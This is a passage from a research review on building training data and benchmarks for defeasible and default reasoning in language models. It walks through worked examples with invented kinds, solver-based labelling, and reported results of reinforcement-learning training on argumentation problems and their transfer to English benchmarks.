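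Each label records whether an update counts for or against a conclusion. In the example, the label shows that the update counts against a work meeting, but not whether a reasoner should stop believing there is one. A model could get every label right and still never withdraw a conclusion, which is close to what Sadhu and colleagues saw in GPT-5-mini. The classification task is also no longer hard. *Hearsay or Fact* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 92.6% on the part of δ-NLI based on image captions, above the human accuracy in the original paper. Writing updates was harder for the models of 2020. Rudinger and colleagues found that they could produce a suitable one at most 68% of the time.

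People who write examples on request also leave patterns in their wording. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) examines such patterns in δ-NLI, where they can let a model guess the label from the update alone. Rudinger and colleagues' experiments also have a selection effect, because they leave out cases in which a writer found it impossible to strengthen or weaken the conclusion. These cases are marked in the released data, *Defeasible-NLI* (2020). A training set needs some of them so that a model also learns when no update should change its judgement of the conclusion.

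Ratings on a scale carry more information than a direction, but they require many raters. *Hearsay or Fact* reports that an earlier dataset, UNLI, averaged two or three ratings per item, with a correlation of about 0.70 between raters. The newer ProbCOPA collected 25 to 30 ratings for each of 210 items. The human ratings covered the whole scale, while those of eight reasoning models clustered near the two ends. Thirty ratings per item give a good picture of what people think, but collecting that many for a million examples would be too expensive. The average rating also can't show that the raters are right.

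A generator can combine several methods. A solver can label examples whose text declares bare generalisations to be rules, arithmetic can label examples that use "most" or "90%", and people can check that the English sentences mean the same as the formulas.

### One example from start to finish

The smallest useful theory has one fact and one default:

- Kip is a tov.
- If something is a tov, then by default it hums.

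A solver for defeasible logic looks for a rule that supports "Kip hums" and finds the default, whose condition holds. It then looks for a proof that Kip doesn't hum, and for rules supporting that conclusion, and finds neither. It reports that "Kip hums" is provable by default but not for certain.

In English, the text is "Tovs hum. Kip is a tov." The program can replace the first sentence with "All tovs hum", "Most tovs hum" or "90% of tovs hum" and leave the rest alone. It asks three questions about each version, and each question names its standard:

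- Certainty: "What must be true about Kip if the text is true?"
- Likelihood: "Someone picked Kip at random from all the tovs. Which is more likely?"
- Default: "Follow a general statement that has no number or quantity word, unless the text gives a reason not to. What should you conclude about Kip?"

The possible answers are "hums", "doesn't hum" and "undetermined". These are clearer than "yes" and "no", because "no" could mean either that Kip doesn't hum or that the conclusion doesn't follow.

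| General statement | Certainty | Likelihood | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tovs hum | Hums | Hums | Hums |
| Most tovs hum | Undetermined | Hums | Not asked |
| 90% of tovs hum | Undetermined | Hums (0.9) | Not asked |
| Tovs hum | Undetermined | Undetermined | Hums |

Because Kip is chosen at random, the step from 90% of tovs to a probability of 0.9 for Kip is simple arithmetic. Without the random choice, that step is disputed. The bare "tovs hum" is labelled "undetermined" for likelihood because a generic can be true when few members of the kind have the property. Two cells are marked "not asked" because theorists disagree about whether "most" and "90%" license a plain default conclusion, and the instruction doesn't cover those two quantifiers.

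To introduce a defeater, the program then adds "All brins are tovs", "Kip is a brin" and a statement about brins in the same style as the one about tovs to every version. It also adds an instruction to the default question that a rule about a narrower kind overrides a rule about a wider one.

| General statements | Certainty | Likelihood | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tovs hum; no brin hums | Drop the item | Drop the item | Drop the item |
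| Most tovs hum; most brins don't | Undetermined | Doesn't hum | Not asked |
| 90% of tovs hum; 20% of brins hum | Undetermined | Doesn't hum (0.2 that Kip hums) | Not asked |
| Tovs hum; brins don't hum | Undetermined | Undetermined | Doesn't hum |

In the last row, the solver finds that both defaults apply and that the one about brins has priority. The first row is contradictory, so every answer follows in classical logic and the item is useless for training. The figures in the third row are consistent only if brins make up at most one eighth of all tovs, because 80% of brins must fall within the 10% of tovs that don't hum. A generator that picks percentages at random must also check that they are consistent.

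The label depends on the kind of defeater. Suppose the program instead adds "The rule about tovs does not apply to a tov with a sore throat" and "Kip has a sore throat" to the first text. These sentences block the default conclusion that Kip hums, and nothing in the text supports the opposite, so the answer to the default question is "undetermined". A corpus needs both defeaters that reverse a conclusion and defeaters that only block it, or a model may learn that every exception reverses the conclusion.

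The solver's input must include even distractors that seem irrelevant, such as "Kip is green". This one doesn't change the answer in the "all" version, or in the default version under most systems. In the 90% version, it leaves the answer undetermined. The text doesn't include the share of green tovs that hum, so once we know that the tov someone picked is green, the probability that it hums could be anything from 0 to 1. To keep the label at 0.9, the program must add that 90% of green tovs hum.

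### What a generator would need

The example leads to six requirements.

1. The question has to state the standard. "Tovs hum. Kip is a tov." has the answer "undetermined" by one standard and "hums" by another, and a training set that contained both labels without the questions would contradict itself. Plain instructions are better than a technical word such as "defeasibly".

2. "Undetermined" has to be a possible answer, and a common enough one that no single answer is a good guess. RuleBERT has no such answer. Its examples assume that any positive statement the solver can't prove is false, so if the text never mentions whether Alice is Joe's parent, the label says that she isn't. LogicNMR and BoardgameQA give each of their three labels to a third of the questions. Balance doesn't guarantee good answers, though. In a harder version of BoardgameQA, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports that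 models chose "unknown" too often.

3. Examples should come in matched sets that differ in one respect, such as the quantifier or the added fact. If all the texts about brins were long and all the others short, a model could get the labels right by length.

4. The text has to say that it contains every fact that matters. Otherwise a careful reader could answer "undetermined" to every default question, on the grounds that Kip might be ill. This is a weaker assumption than RuleBERT's. It doesn't make unmentioned things false, but only allows the reader to stop looking for exceptions.

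5. Several solvers should label each problem, and the program should drop or mark the problems on which they disagree. Some disagreements are worse than others. On the six questions that separate the main readings, no formal system concludes the opposite of what another concludes. One draws a conclusion and another draws none. Such problems can stay in the corpus if the instructions settle them, for instance by saying that an animal that is unusual in one way is presumed normal in others. The case of the professor who snores in the library should go, because two respectable ways of ranking arguments lead to opposite answers. System P shouldn't have a veto, since it withholds judgement as soon as the text mentions Kip's colour.

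6. The wording has to vary, and so do the number of facts, the length of the arguments and the order of the sentences. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) tests models on paraphrases of δ-NLI items for this reason. RoBERTa's collapse on LogicNMR problems with a different number of facts shows that the structure of a problem needs to vary as much as its phrasing.

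Sadhu and colleagues generate their invented names from the letter patterns of real words. But a model trained only on invented kinds such as tovs gets no practice in deciding which real facts are relevant. BoardgameQA provides some of this practice by leaving out part of the background. For example, the text may say that a dog is in Montreal, while the rule is about dogs in Canada. The label is still reliable because the missing fact, that Montreal is in Canada, is not in dispute.

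### When the checker is right and the task is wrong

A program can meet all six requirements and still generate problems that are too easy in some unexpected way. The October 2026 revision of *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) reports this flaw in its own dataset. The dataset contains 225,507 tasks based on the Gene Ontology, a curated database about genes and what their products do. Most of these tasks require the model to supply a missing fact or rule, but 123 require it to supply an exception that stops the theory from making a prediction contradicted by an observation.

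The checker adds the proposed exception to the theory, computes everything that now follows in defeasible logic, and accepts the exception if the wrong prediction is gone and every other prediction remains. This works better than comparing the model's answer with a single reference answer, because a theory can often be repaired in more than one way.

However, a simple symbolic procedure solved all 336 test tasks. In terms of tovs, suppose the theory predicts that Kip, Lum and Mo all hum, and we observe that Kip doesn't. Kip and Lum are brins and Mo isn't. The exception "except Kip" removes the wrong prediction and keeps the other two, so the checker accepts it. The checker would accept it even if Kip's silence had nothing to do with being a brin. Cooper and colleagues traced the fault to the dataset's rules, of which there were more than three million, each with a single fact about a single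 individual as its condition.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol also solved every task with both of the prompts that Cooper and colleagues tried. Four other models did not, but their failures had little to do with exceptions. All but 36 of their 1,054 wrong responses either broke the required format or ran out of space. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, solved 133 of the 336 tasks with one prompt and all 336 with the other.

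Cooper and colleagues propose to add other individuals to each task. Some should lose the prediction along with the observed one, and others should keep it. The checker would accept an exception only if

predictions withdrawn = the contradicted prediction + the predictions about similar cases

In the example, "except Kip" would fail because Lum would still be expected to hum, and "except all tovs" would fail because Mo would not be expected to hum. "Except brins" would pass, as would any other permitted exception with the same effect. Batzoglou's tests on new worlds have a similar purpose, but here the model can see the other cases because they are part of the problem.

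The model can't see which cases are supposed to change, so a task could penalise it for sensible caution. One silent brin, for example, doesn't show that brins in general are silent. To prevent this, Cooper and colleagues require that a search program using only the visible evidence be able to solve every task. Once they finish the new tasks, they plan to train one model on exceptions that the checker accepted and another on exceptions that it rejected, with the same prompts, to find out whether correct examples teach anything beyond the format.

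### Natural sentences and real exceptions

Templates such as "tovs hum" are much shorter than the generics that people write. *MGEN* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2025) collects 4.1 million general statements from websites and academic papers, each with its source document. Over three million are generics, which average more than 16 words. The rest contain one of 11 quantifying words, including "most" (173,021 sentences), "all" (82,752), "usually" (59,148) and "normally" (8,763). When two people checked a sample of 300 sentences, 87% of their judgements were that the sentence was a generalisation.

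The collection is a good source of wording. A program could keep the structure of a real sentence and replace its nouns and verbs with invented ones, which would give more variety than hand-written templates. It could also identify which quantifiers people use for which subjects. But the sentences have no labels for what follows from them. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues avoided artificial generics because judging whether one is acceptable requires either a theory of generics or a large study with human judges. Turning their sentences into reasoning problems would also require a theory or human judges, to decide what follows from each sentence. The sentences also come from text that developers commonly use to train language models, so they are less suitable for tests than for training.

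*Penguins Don't Fly* (Allaway, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) describes a generator that takes a generic such as "birds can fly" and writes cases where it holds ("owls can fly") and cases where it doesn't ("penguins can't fly"). The generator looks up subtypes of the kind in a knowledge base and gets more from GPT-3. GPT-2, a smaller model, then completes sentences such as "Penguins can't…" under constraints on which words may appear. Two filters trained on human judgements remove sentences that are false, vague or irrelevant. The generator produced about 19,000 examples for some 650 generics, including 6,297 exceptions. The examples' precision was 12.8 percentage points higher than that of examples GPT-3 wrote by itself. Current models would probably write better examples without such help, but the program would still have to check them.

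Not all of these exceptions are defeaters. Allaway and colleagues distinguish generics whose property is essential to the kind, such as "stars produce radiation". An "exception" to one of these is another property of that kind of thing, such as "stars produce light". It corrects someone who thinks stars produce only radiation, but it gives no reason to doubt that a particular star produces radiation. If a program added it to a problem as a defeater, the label would be wrong. A training set needs exceptions like penguins, and the text should still state that penguins can't fly, so that the label depends on what the reader has been told.

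Finally, people need to check the English. *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite statements about contracts, tax law and clinical trials in forms such as "[Rule] unless [Exception]". The researchers then inspected 100 results from each benchmark by hand to confirm that the sentences still matched their labels. A solver can't do this check, because it processes only the formula. If a template turns "the rule about tovs does not apply" into "tovs do not hum", the solver's label stays "undetermined" even though the English sentence supports "doesn't hum".

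## What training on defeasible rules has changed

Labels from a solver are useful for everyday reasoning only if a model can apply what it learns to sentences no solver has checked.

There is good reason to expect this. Someone who reads "birds fly, but penguins don't" has to understand the sentences and then work out what follows when they conflict. A model gets plenty of practice at the first step from ordinary text, and formal problems could provide practice at the second. There is a precedent in deduction, where training on the FLD corpus improved scores in mathematics and coding as well as logic. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that take several steps to answer. Models were trained on artificial problems and rewarded only for correct final answers. As training went on, their written reasoning about real-world questions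 also contained more correct intermediate answers, so they had learned more than the format of the artificial problems.

One objection to training on formal problems is that they list every exception that matters, so they give no practice at noticing unlisted ones. Kirkpatrick and Sterken distinguish pure default reasoning, which uses only the premises given, from commonsense reasoning, which uses background knowledge. We need the second kind to conclude that John's hand is hurt because he put it in a fire. Training on formal problems may also teach a model the conventions of one formal system, which will sometimes be wrong for text that follows others. Transfer is limited even in deduction. *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?* (2025) found that training on a small set of artificial proofs was enough for a model to outperform GPT-4o on such proofs, but accuracy fell sharply on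 longer ones. The paper calls the gap between specialised models and real-world problems a key hurdle.

### Twelve tasks and a symbolic engine

The most direct test so far is *ArgGYM*, published in September 2026 and revised in November. Its problems are small theories in ASPIC+, the framework in which arguments can undermine, rebut or undercut each other. Nearly all the problems are written in symbols rather than English.

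In six of the twelve tasks, the model has to analyse a theory, for example by working out which claims stand once all the attacks have been weighed. In the other six, it has to change a theory. For example, if a theory about tovs supports "Kip hums", the model might have to overturn that conclusion, perhaps by adding the fact that Kip has a sore throat and a stronger rule that tovs with sore throats don't hum.

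A symbolic engine computes the correct answers to the analysis tasks. For the other tasks, it applies the model's proposed change and recomputes what follows, so any change that works within the task's rules counts as correct. Switching to an independently written engine never changed an overall score by more than 0.1 percentage points.

The fixed test has 1,440 problems. There are two for each combination of task, level of complexity (15 levels), way of comparing arguments (last-link or weakest-link) and way of comparing sets of rules (two ways). The researchers tested 18 models, many of them with several settings for how long to reason. Scores ranged from zero for the smallest model to 82.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro came next with 62.9%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 45.0%. The researchers did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models.

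An answer counts as correct only if every part of it is correct, so the scores look worse than the individual judgements behind them. When Qwen3.5-27B had to give the status of several claims, its partial-credit score was 88.7 out of 100, but only 35.8% of its answers were completely correct. Partial credit may be the better guide for a single question about Tweety, but complete correctness matters more in a legal case where one wrong status changes the outcome.

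### How the training worked

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using the engine as the judge. Each round of training had five steps:

1. A program picked 18 problems from a pool of 8,200 new ones, none of which were in the tests.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, reasoning at length before each answer.
3. The engine gave a reward of 1 for a completely correct answer and 0 for a wrong or unfinished one. On four of the analysis tasks, a partly correct answer could earn up to 0.3.
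4. The training algorithm compared each answer with the other answers to the same problem, then adjusted the model to make the better ones more likely.
5. The program updated its choice of problems, favouring types that the model solved about half the time.

The comparison in step 4 uses the formula

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 answers) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If four of the 16 answers are correct and the rest earn nothing, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happened with problems that required the model to add priorities under the weakest-link principle. Only 1 of 2,480 answers to these problems earned a reward during training, and the trained model still solved none of them in the tests.

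After 200 rounds, the researchers tested the model on another 1,440 problems kept out of training. The rate of complete success had risen from 20.4% to 53.3%.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing a theory** | **24.4%** | **80.0%** |
| Overturn a conclusion | 15.0% | 89.7% |
| Restore a conclusion that is under attack | 21.7% | 89.4% |
| Overturn one conclusion and restore another | 25.8% | 92.5% |
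| Establish the opposite conclusion without new strict rules | 20.0% | 83.6% |
| The same, with new strict rules allowed | 24.2% | 79.2% |
| Add priorities that produce a given result | 40.0% | 45.8% |
| **Analysing a theory** | **16.4%** | **26.6%** |
| Give the status of several claims | 13.3% | 33.9% |
| Turn a description in English into a theory | 7.5% | 23.1% |
| Say which claims change after an update | 1.7% | 13.1% |
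| Explain why a claim fails | 15.8% | 24.4% |
| Apply a specified standard of acceptance | 12.5% | 17.8% |
| List the steps that support a claim | 47.5% | 47.2% |

Training raised the model's success rate from 6.2% to 38.4% at levels 13 to 15, which were more complex than anything in training, so the model had not simply memorised kinds of problem. The gain was also not mainly due to finishing more answers within the length limit, since 78% of the improvement in changing theories would remain even if every unfinished answer from the untrained model were counted as correct.

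Someone who hears that Tweety is a penguin has to work out which of their beliefs change. The task about updates is the closest to this kind of everyday reasoning, and the trained model still failed about 87% of its problems. Changing a theory may be easier to learn than analysing one completely, because one good method of attack works on many theories, whereas a complete analysis has to follow every argument in the theory.

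### Transfer to ordinary sentences

The researchers also tested the model on datasets written in English, with these results:

| Dataset | Before | After | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA | 92.8% | 93.9% | +1.1 (0.8 to 1.5) |
| LogicNMR | 94.1% | 95.5% | +1.4 (1.0 to 1.8) |
| δ-NLI | 82.4% | 84.4% | +2.0 (1.5 to 2.5) |
| DEFREASING | 70.0% | 70.2% | +0.2 (−0.4 to 0.8) |
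| Belief-R | 49.9% | 49.6% | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.3) |
| LogicBench, all questions | 84.4% | 84.2% | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| LogicBench, yes-or-no questions about defaults | 77.0% | 75.1% | −2.0 (−3.9 to −0.2) |

BoardgameQA and LogicNMR state their rules and exceptions explicitly, as the training problems do. The model had little room to improve on either, so the small average gains may understate what it learned. On BoardgameQA problems that take three steps, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 93.3%. But it fell slightly on one-step problems, and it fell from 94.1% to 89.2% in a version with only two possible answers. Further training didn't increase transfer to BoardgameQA. Between rounds 100 and 200, success on the held-out formal problems rose from 44.4% to 53.3%, while accuracy on BoardgameQA fell from 94.9% to 93.9%.

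The gain on δ-NLI, the dataset with the toddlers and the work meeting, is more surprising because those questions depend on background knowledge. Part of the gain came from the trained model giving readable answers to more questions. On questions where both versions gave a readable answer, accuracy rose by only about one point, from 84.5% to 85.6%.

DEFREASING had little room to show an improvement on four of its five types of question, because the untrained model already scored above 90% on them. On the fifth, one of the two types in which new information strengthens the conclusion, the score rose from 5.4% to 6.1% after training.

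*Belief Revision* (2024) introduced Belief-R, a test for language models based on Ruth Byrne's experiment about a woman who will go to a play if she meets her friend. The model chooses between "she will go", "she won't go" and "she may or may not go", once before the sentence about having enough money is added and once after. The new sentence should change the answer in some problems but not in others. The overall score is the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of problem, so a model that never changes its answer gets about 50%. Qwen3.5-4B scored about 50% both before and after training. On problems where the answer should change, its accuracy was 2.4% before training and 1.6% after.

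This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to train models to revise their conclusions, but the training did not teach the model to treat these sentences differently. In ASPIC+, a second rule with the same conclusion attacks nothing. Many people take the sentence about money as a hint, but the formal problems contain no such hints.

Outside the training tasks, accuracy rose most on a set of difficult science questions (5.4 points) and on programming problems (5.3 points). These gains were unrelated to defaults and came largely from the model reaching its length limit less often. So some of what it learned was how to finish its reasoning within the limit, which would also help on any test with long answers.

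### Worse reasoning or another convention?

The loss on *LogicBench* (2024) is one of several signs that the training did some harm. Accuracy also fell on one-step BoardgameQA problems, and from 28.1% to 24.6% on the simplest questions about defaults in Multi-LogiEval, another test of logic. LogicBench covers 25 patterns of inference, and its questions about defaults adapt Lifschitz's benchmark problems, which GPT-3.5 wrote up as short stories.

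Some of the marked answers assume an unstated convention. One story says that most birds migrate south and that hummingbirds don't. The question is whether this means that all other birds migrate, and the marked answer is "yes". If "most" gives a proportion, the answer should be "no", because nothing in the story rules out other exceptions. Another story mentions a species of cat that doesn't meow, and the marked answer is that exactly one species doesn't. This follows if we assume as few exceptions as possible, as in circumscription, but ASPIC+ has no such rule.

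The training may therefore have made the model more cautious rather than worse at reasoning. One of the two question types with a clear decline fits this explanation. In one example, cars have four wheels, wheels typically have spokes, and at least one wheel has none. The answer marked correct is that cars have four wheels with spokes, but a cautious reasoner might object that the wheel without spokes could be on a car. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about defaults, where the model only has to pick the best of four conclusions, rose slightly from 73.8% to 74.6%, which also fits the explanation.

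Other results don't fit this explanation. The questions about "exactly one" exception depend most obviously on a convention, yet accuracy on them barely changed. The other type of question on which accuracy clearly fell involves conflicting witnesses. If John says that Sally was in the store, Jane says she wasn't, and John is more reliable, the answer marked correct is that Sally was there. ASPIC+ gives the same answer when John's evidence has priority, so practice with ASPIC+ should have helped.

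Chance is a third possibility. Two points on 440 questions is about nine questions, and the decline on wheels and similar cases is fewer than three questions out of 40. Scores on one or two of the eight question types might fall by chance.

Counting existing answers would help to decide whether a model has become more cautious or worse at reasoning. *LogicBench* includes questions in opposite forms, such as whether the story implies that cars have four wheels with spokes and whether it implies that they don't. A more cautious model will answer "no" to both, while one that reasons worse will sometimes answer "yes" to the wrong one.

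The researchers could then put the same questions to both versions of the model, stating which standard to apply. One wording would ask what must be true. The other would tell the model to apply every general statement unless the story gives a reason not to, and to assume no exceptions beyond those mentioned. If the trained model does as well as the original under the second wording, it had adopted a different convention, but if it still does worse, its reasoning has suffered. People would need to check the stories first, because some are faulty under any convention. For example, one story treats John and Sara as disagreeing when he says that a car is in the driveway and she says that it isn't in the garage, although both can be right.

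There is some evidence that the training favoured the last-link principle. When formal problems that used this principle were changed to ask about the same theories under the weakest-link principle, the trained model's success rate fell from 55.0% to 30.0%, while the untrained model's fell only from 23.3% to 20.0%. However, weakest-link comparisons can involve more rules and premises, so they may be harder to learn.

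All these results come from one model and one training run. The researchers measured the final version three times, which shows how much its answers vary but not how much a second run would differ. They didn't train a comparison model on ordinary deduction for the same length of time, so we can't tell how much of the transfer came from defeasible rules in particular. *ArgGYM* ranks rules without giving them probabilities, so it offers no practice with "most birds fly" or "90% of birds fly".

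### Practice with changing evidence

Park, Lim and Choi (2026) studied what happens when a reason for a conclusion disappears in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority at first, so the answer is B. If the researchers then withdraw B's priority but B also has the highest score, the answer should still be B.

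Ten models all chose correctly at first. After a reason for the conclusion was withdrawn, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it shouldn't. They tended to drop the conclusion along with the reason. Models failed in the opposite way on Belief-R, so it would be wrong to say that language models in general revise their conclusions too rarely or too readily.

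Telling the models to consider the remaining evidence raised scores by only about three points on average. Training on a few hundred examples helped much more, but mostly on problems like the training examples. The table gives average changes for five models on two sets of logic problems (FOLIO and ProofWriter) and one set about tracking a changing situation (bAbI).

| Test | Answer should stay: trained on the same kind of problem | Answer should stay: trained on choosing candidates | Answer should change: trained on choosing candidates |
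|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | +36.1 | +6.0 | −3.6 |
| ProofWriter | +53.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| bAbI | +31.5 | +5.8 | +5.1 |

Some of the transfer apparently occurred because Gemma 3 4B became less likely to change its answers, whether or not it should. After training on candidates, its FOLIO score rose from 7.2% to 30.6% on problems where the answer should stay the same, but fell from 89.8% to 77.4% on problems where it should change. Tests of revision therefore need both kinds of problem, and averaging the two scores can hide a trade-off.

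*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to find simple hypotheses that explain a set of observations. Accuracy on new problems from the same generator rose by 11.0 points for the simplest structures and by 1.5 points for the most complex. The training teaches the model to propose general rules rather than apply them, and the result doesn't cover ordinary text.

### Practice with probabilities

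Training on graded answers has transferred more broadly. For *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short stories about sport, healthcare and other subjects. In one kind of story, an athlete wins consistently but loses one match, and the question is how strong the athlete is on a scale from 0 to 100. The model also wrote a program that expressed the story's assumptions as probabilities, and running the program gave a probability for each possible answer. The dataset has 14,912 stories and 59,633 questions.

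Zhang and colleagues trained two small models to match these probabilities, much as RuleBERT was trained to do for true-or-false answers. This worked better than training on the average answer alone. The trained models were also more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro on stories whose structure they hadn't seen, agreed more closely with people's judgements, and improved on seven outside benchmarks. However, the accuracy of the labels depends on the assumptions in the programs, which a language model also chose.

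A label should also record what the evidence supports, which may differ from what turned out to be true. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that had learned to recommend flights. The models had five rounds to work out a user's tastes, and after each recommendation they saw which of three flights the user preferred. One model had trained on the user's actual choices, and the other on the recommendations of a program that updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule. The program's recommendations were sometimes wrong.

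The second model agreed with the program's best recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the first. Its uncertainty also followed the program's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.30. By the same reasoning, if 90% of tovs hum and nobody has yet heard a tov called Kip, the label for Kip should be "probably hums", even if Kip is in fact silent. But this study covers a single task, and its premises are examples of a user's choices rather than general statements.

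### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains a model on matched versions of a text that differ only in "all", "most" or no quantifier, and then tests it on text that people wrote. Such an experiment could use the problems about tovs and brins, with separate questions about what is certain, what is likely and what to conclude by default. The problems should be in English, because *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared training data in ordinary language with data in logical symbols and found that ordinary language was particularly effective at teaching reasoning patterns that carried over to other tests.

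At least two comparison models would need to train for just as long. One would train only on the "all" versions, to measure the effect of deduction practice alone. The other would train on every text but receive rewards only for finishing its answers in the right format. Cooper and colleagues plan a similar control for their work on exceptions, and separate tests on problem families and biological classes absent from the model's training data.

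The test texts could come from local news, travel guides or instructions. For example, a guide might say that cafés in a town close on Mondays, and Rosa is going to one on a Monday. The researchers would ask whether the café is certain to be closed, and whether it is reasonable to expect that it will be. They would ask both questions with the rule worded as "all cafés", "most cafés" and plain "cafés", and count a model as correct only if it gets both right. Then they would add that the café is inside the railway station. No rule in the guide mentions stations, but many readers would now be less sure that the café will be closed. The labels for this last step would have to come from a large group of people.

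The test would also have to be large enough to detect a small effect. With 440 questions, the *LogicBench* result was uncertain by almost two points either way. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to one point would take about 1,500 questions. Several training runs on more than one model would show whether the effect repeats.

If the model with matched training beats both comparison models on the guidebook questions, its practice with quantifiers and defaults has transferred to those questions. If the model that saw only "all" does as well as the matched model, the benefit came from general practice at reasoning. If the matched model starts to answer that it is unreasonable to expect a closed café, it has learned to treat generalisations as unreliable instead of how to use them.
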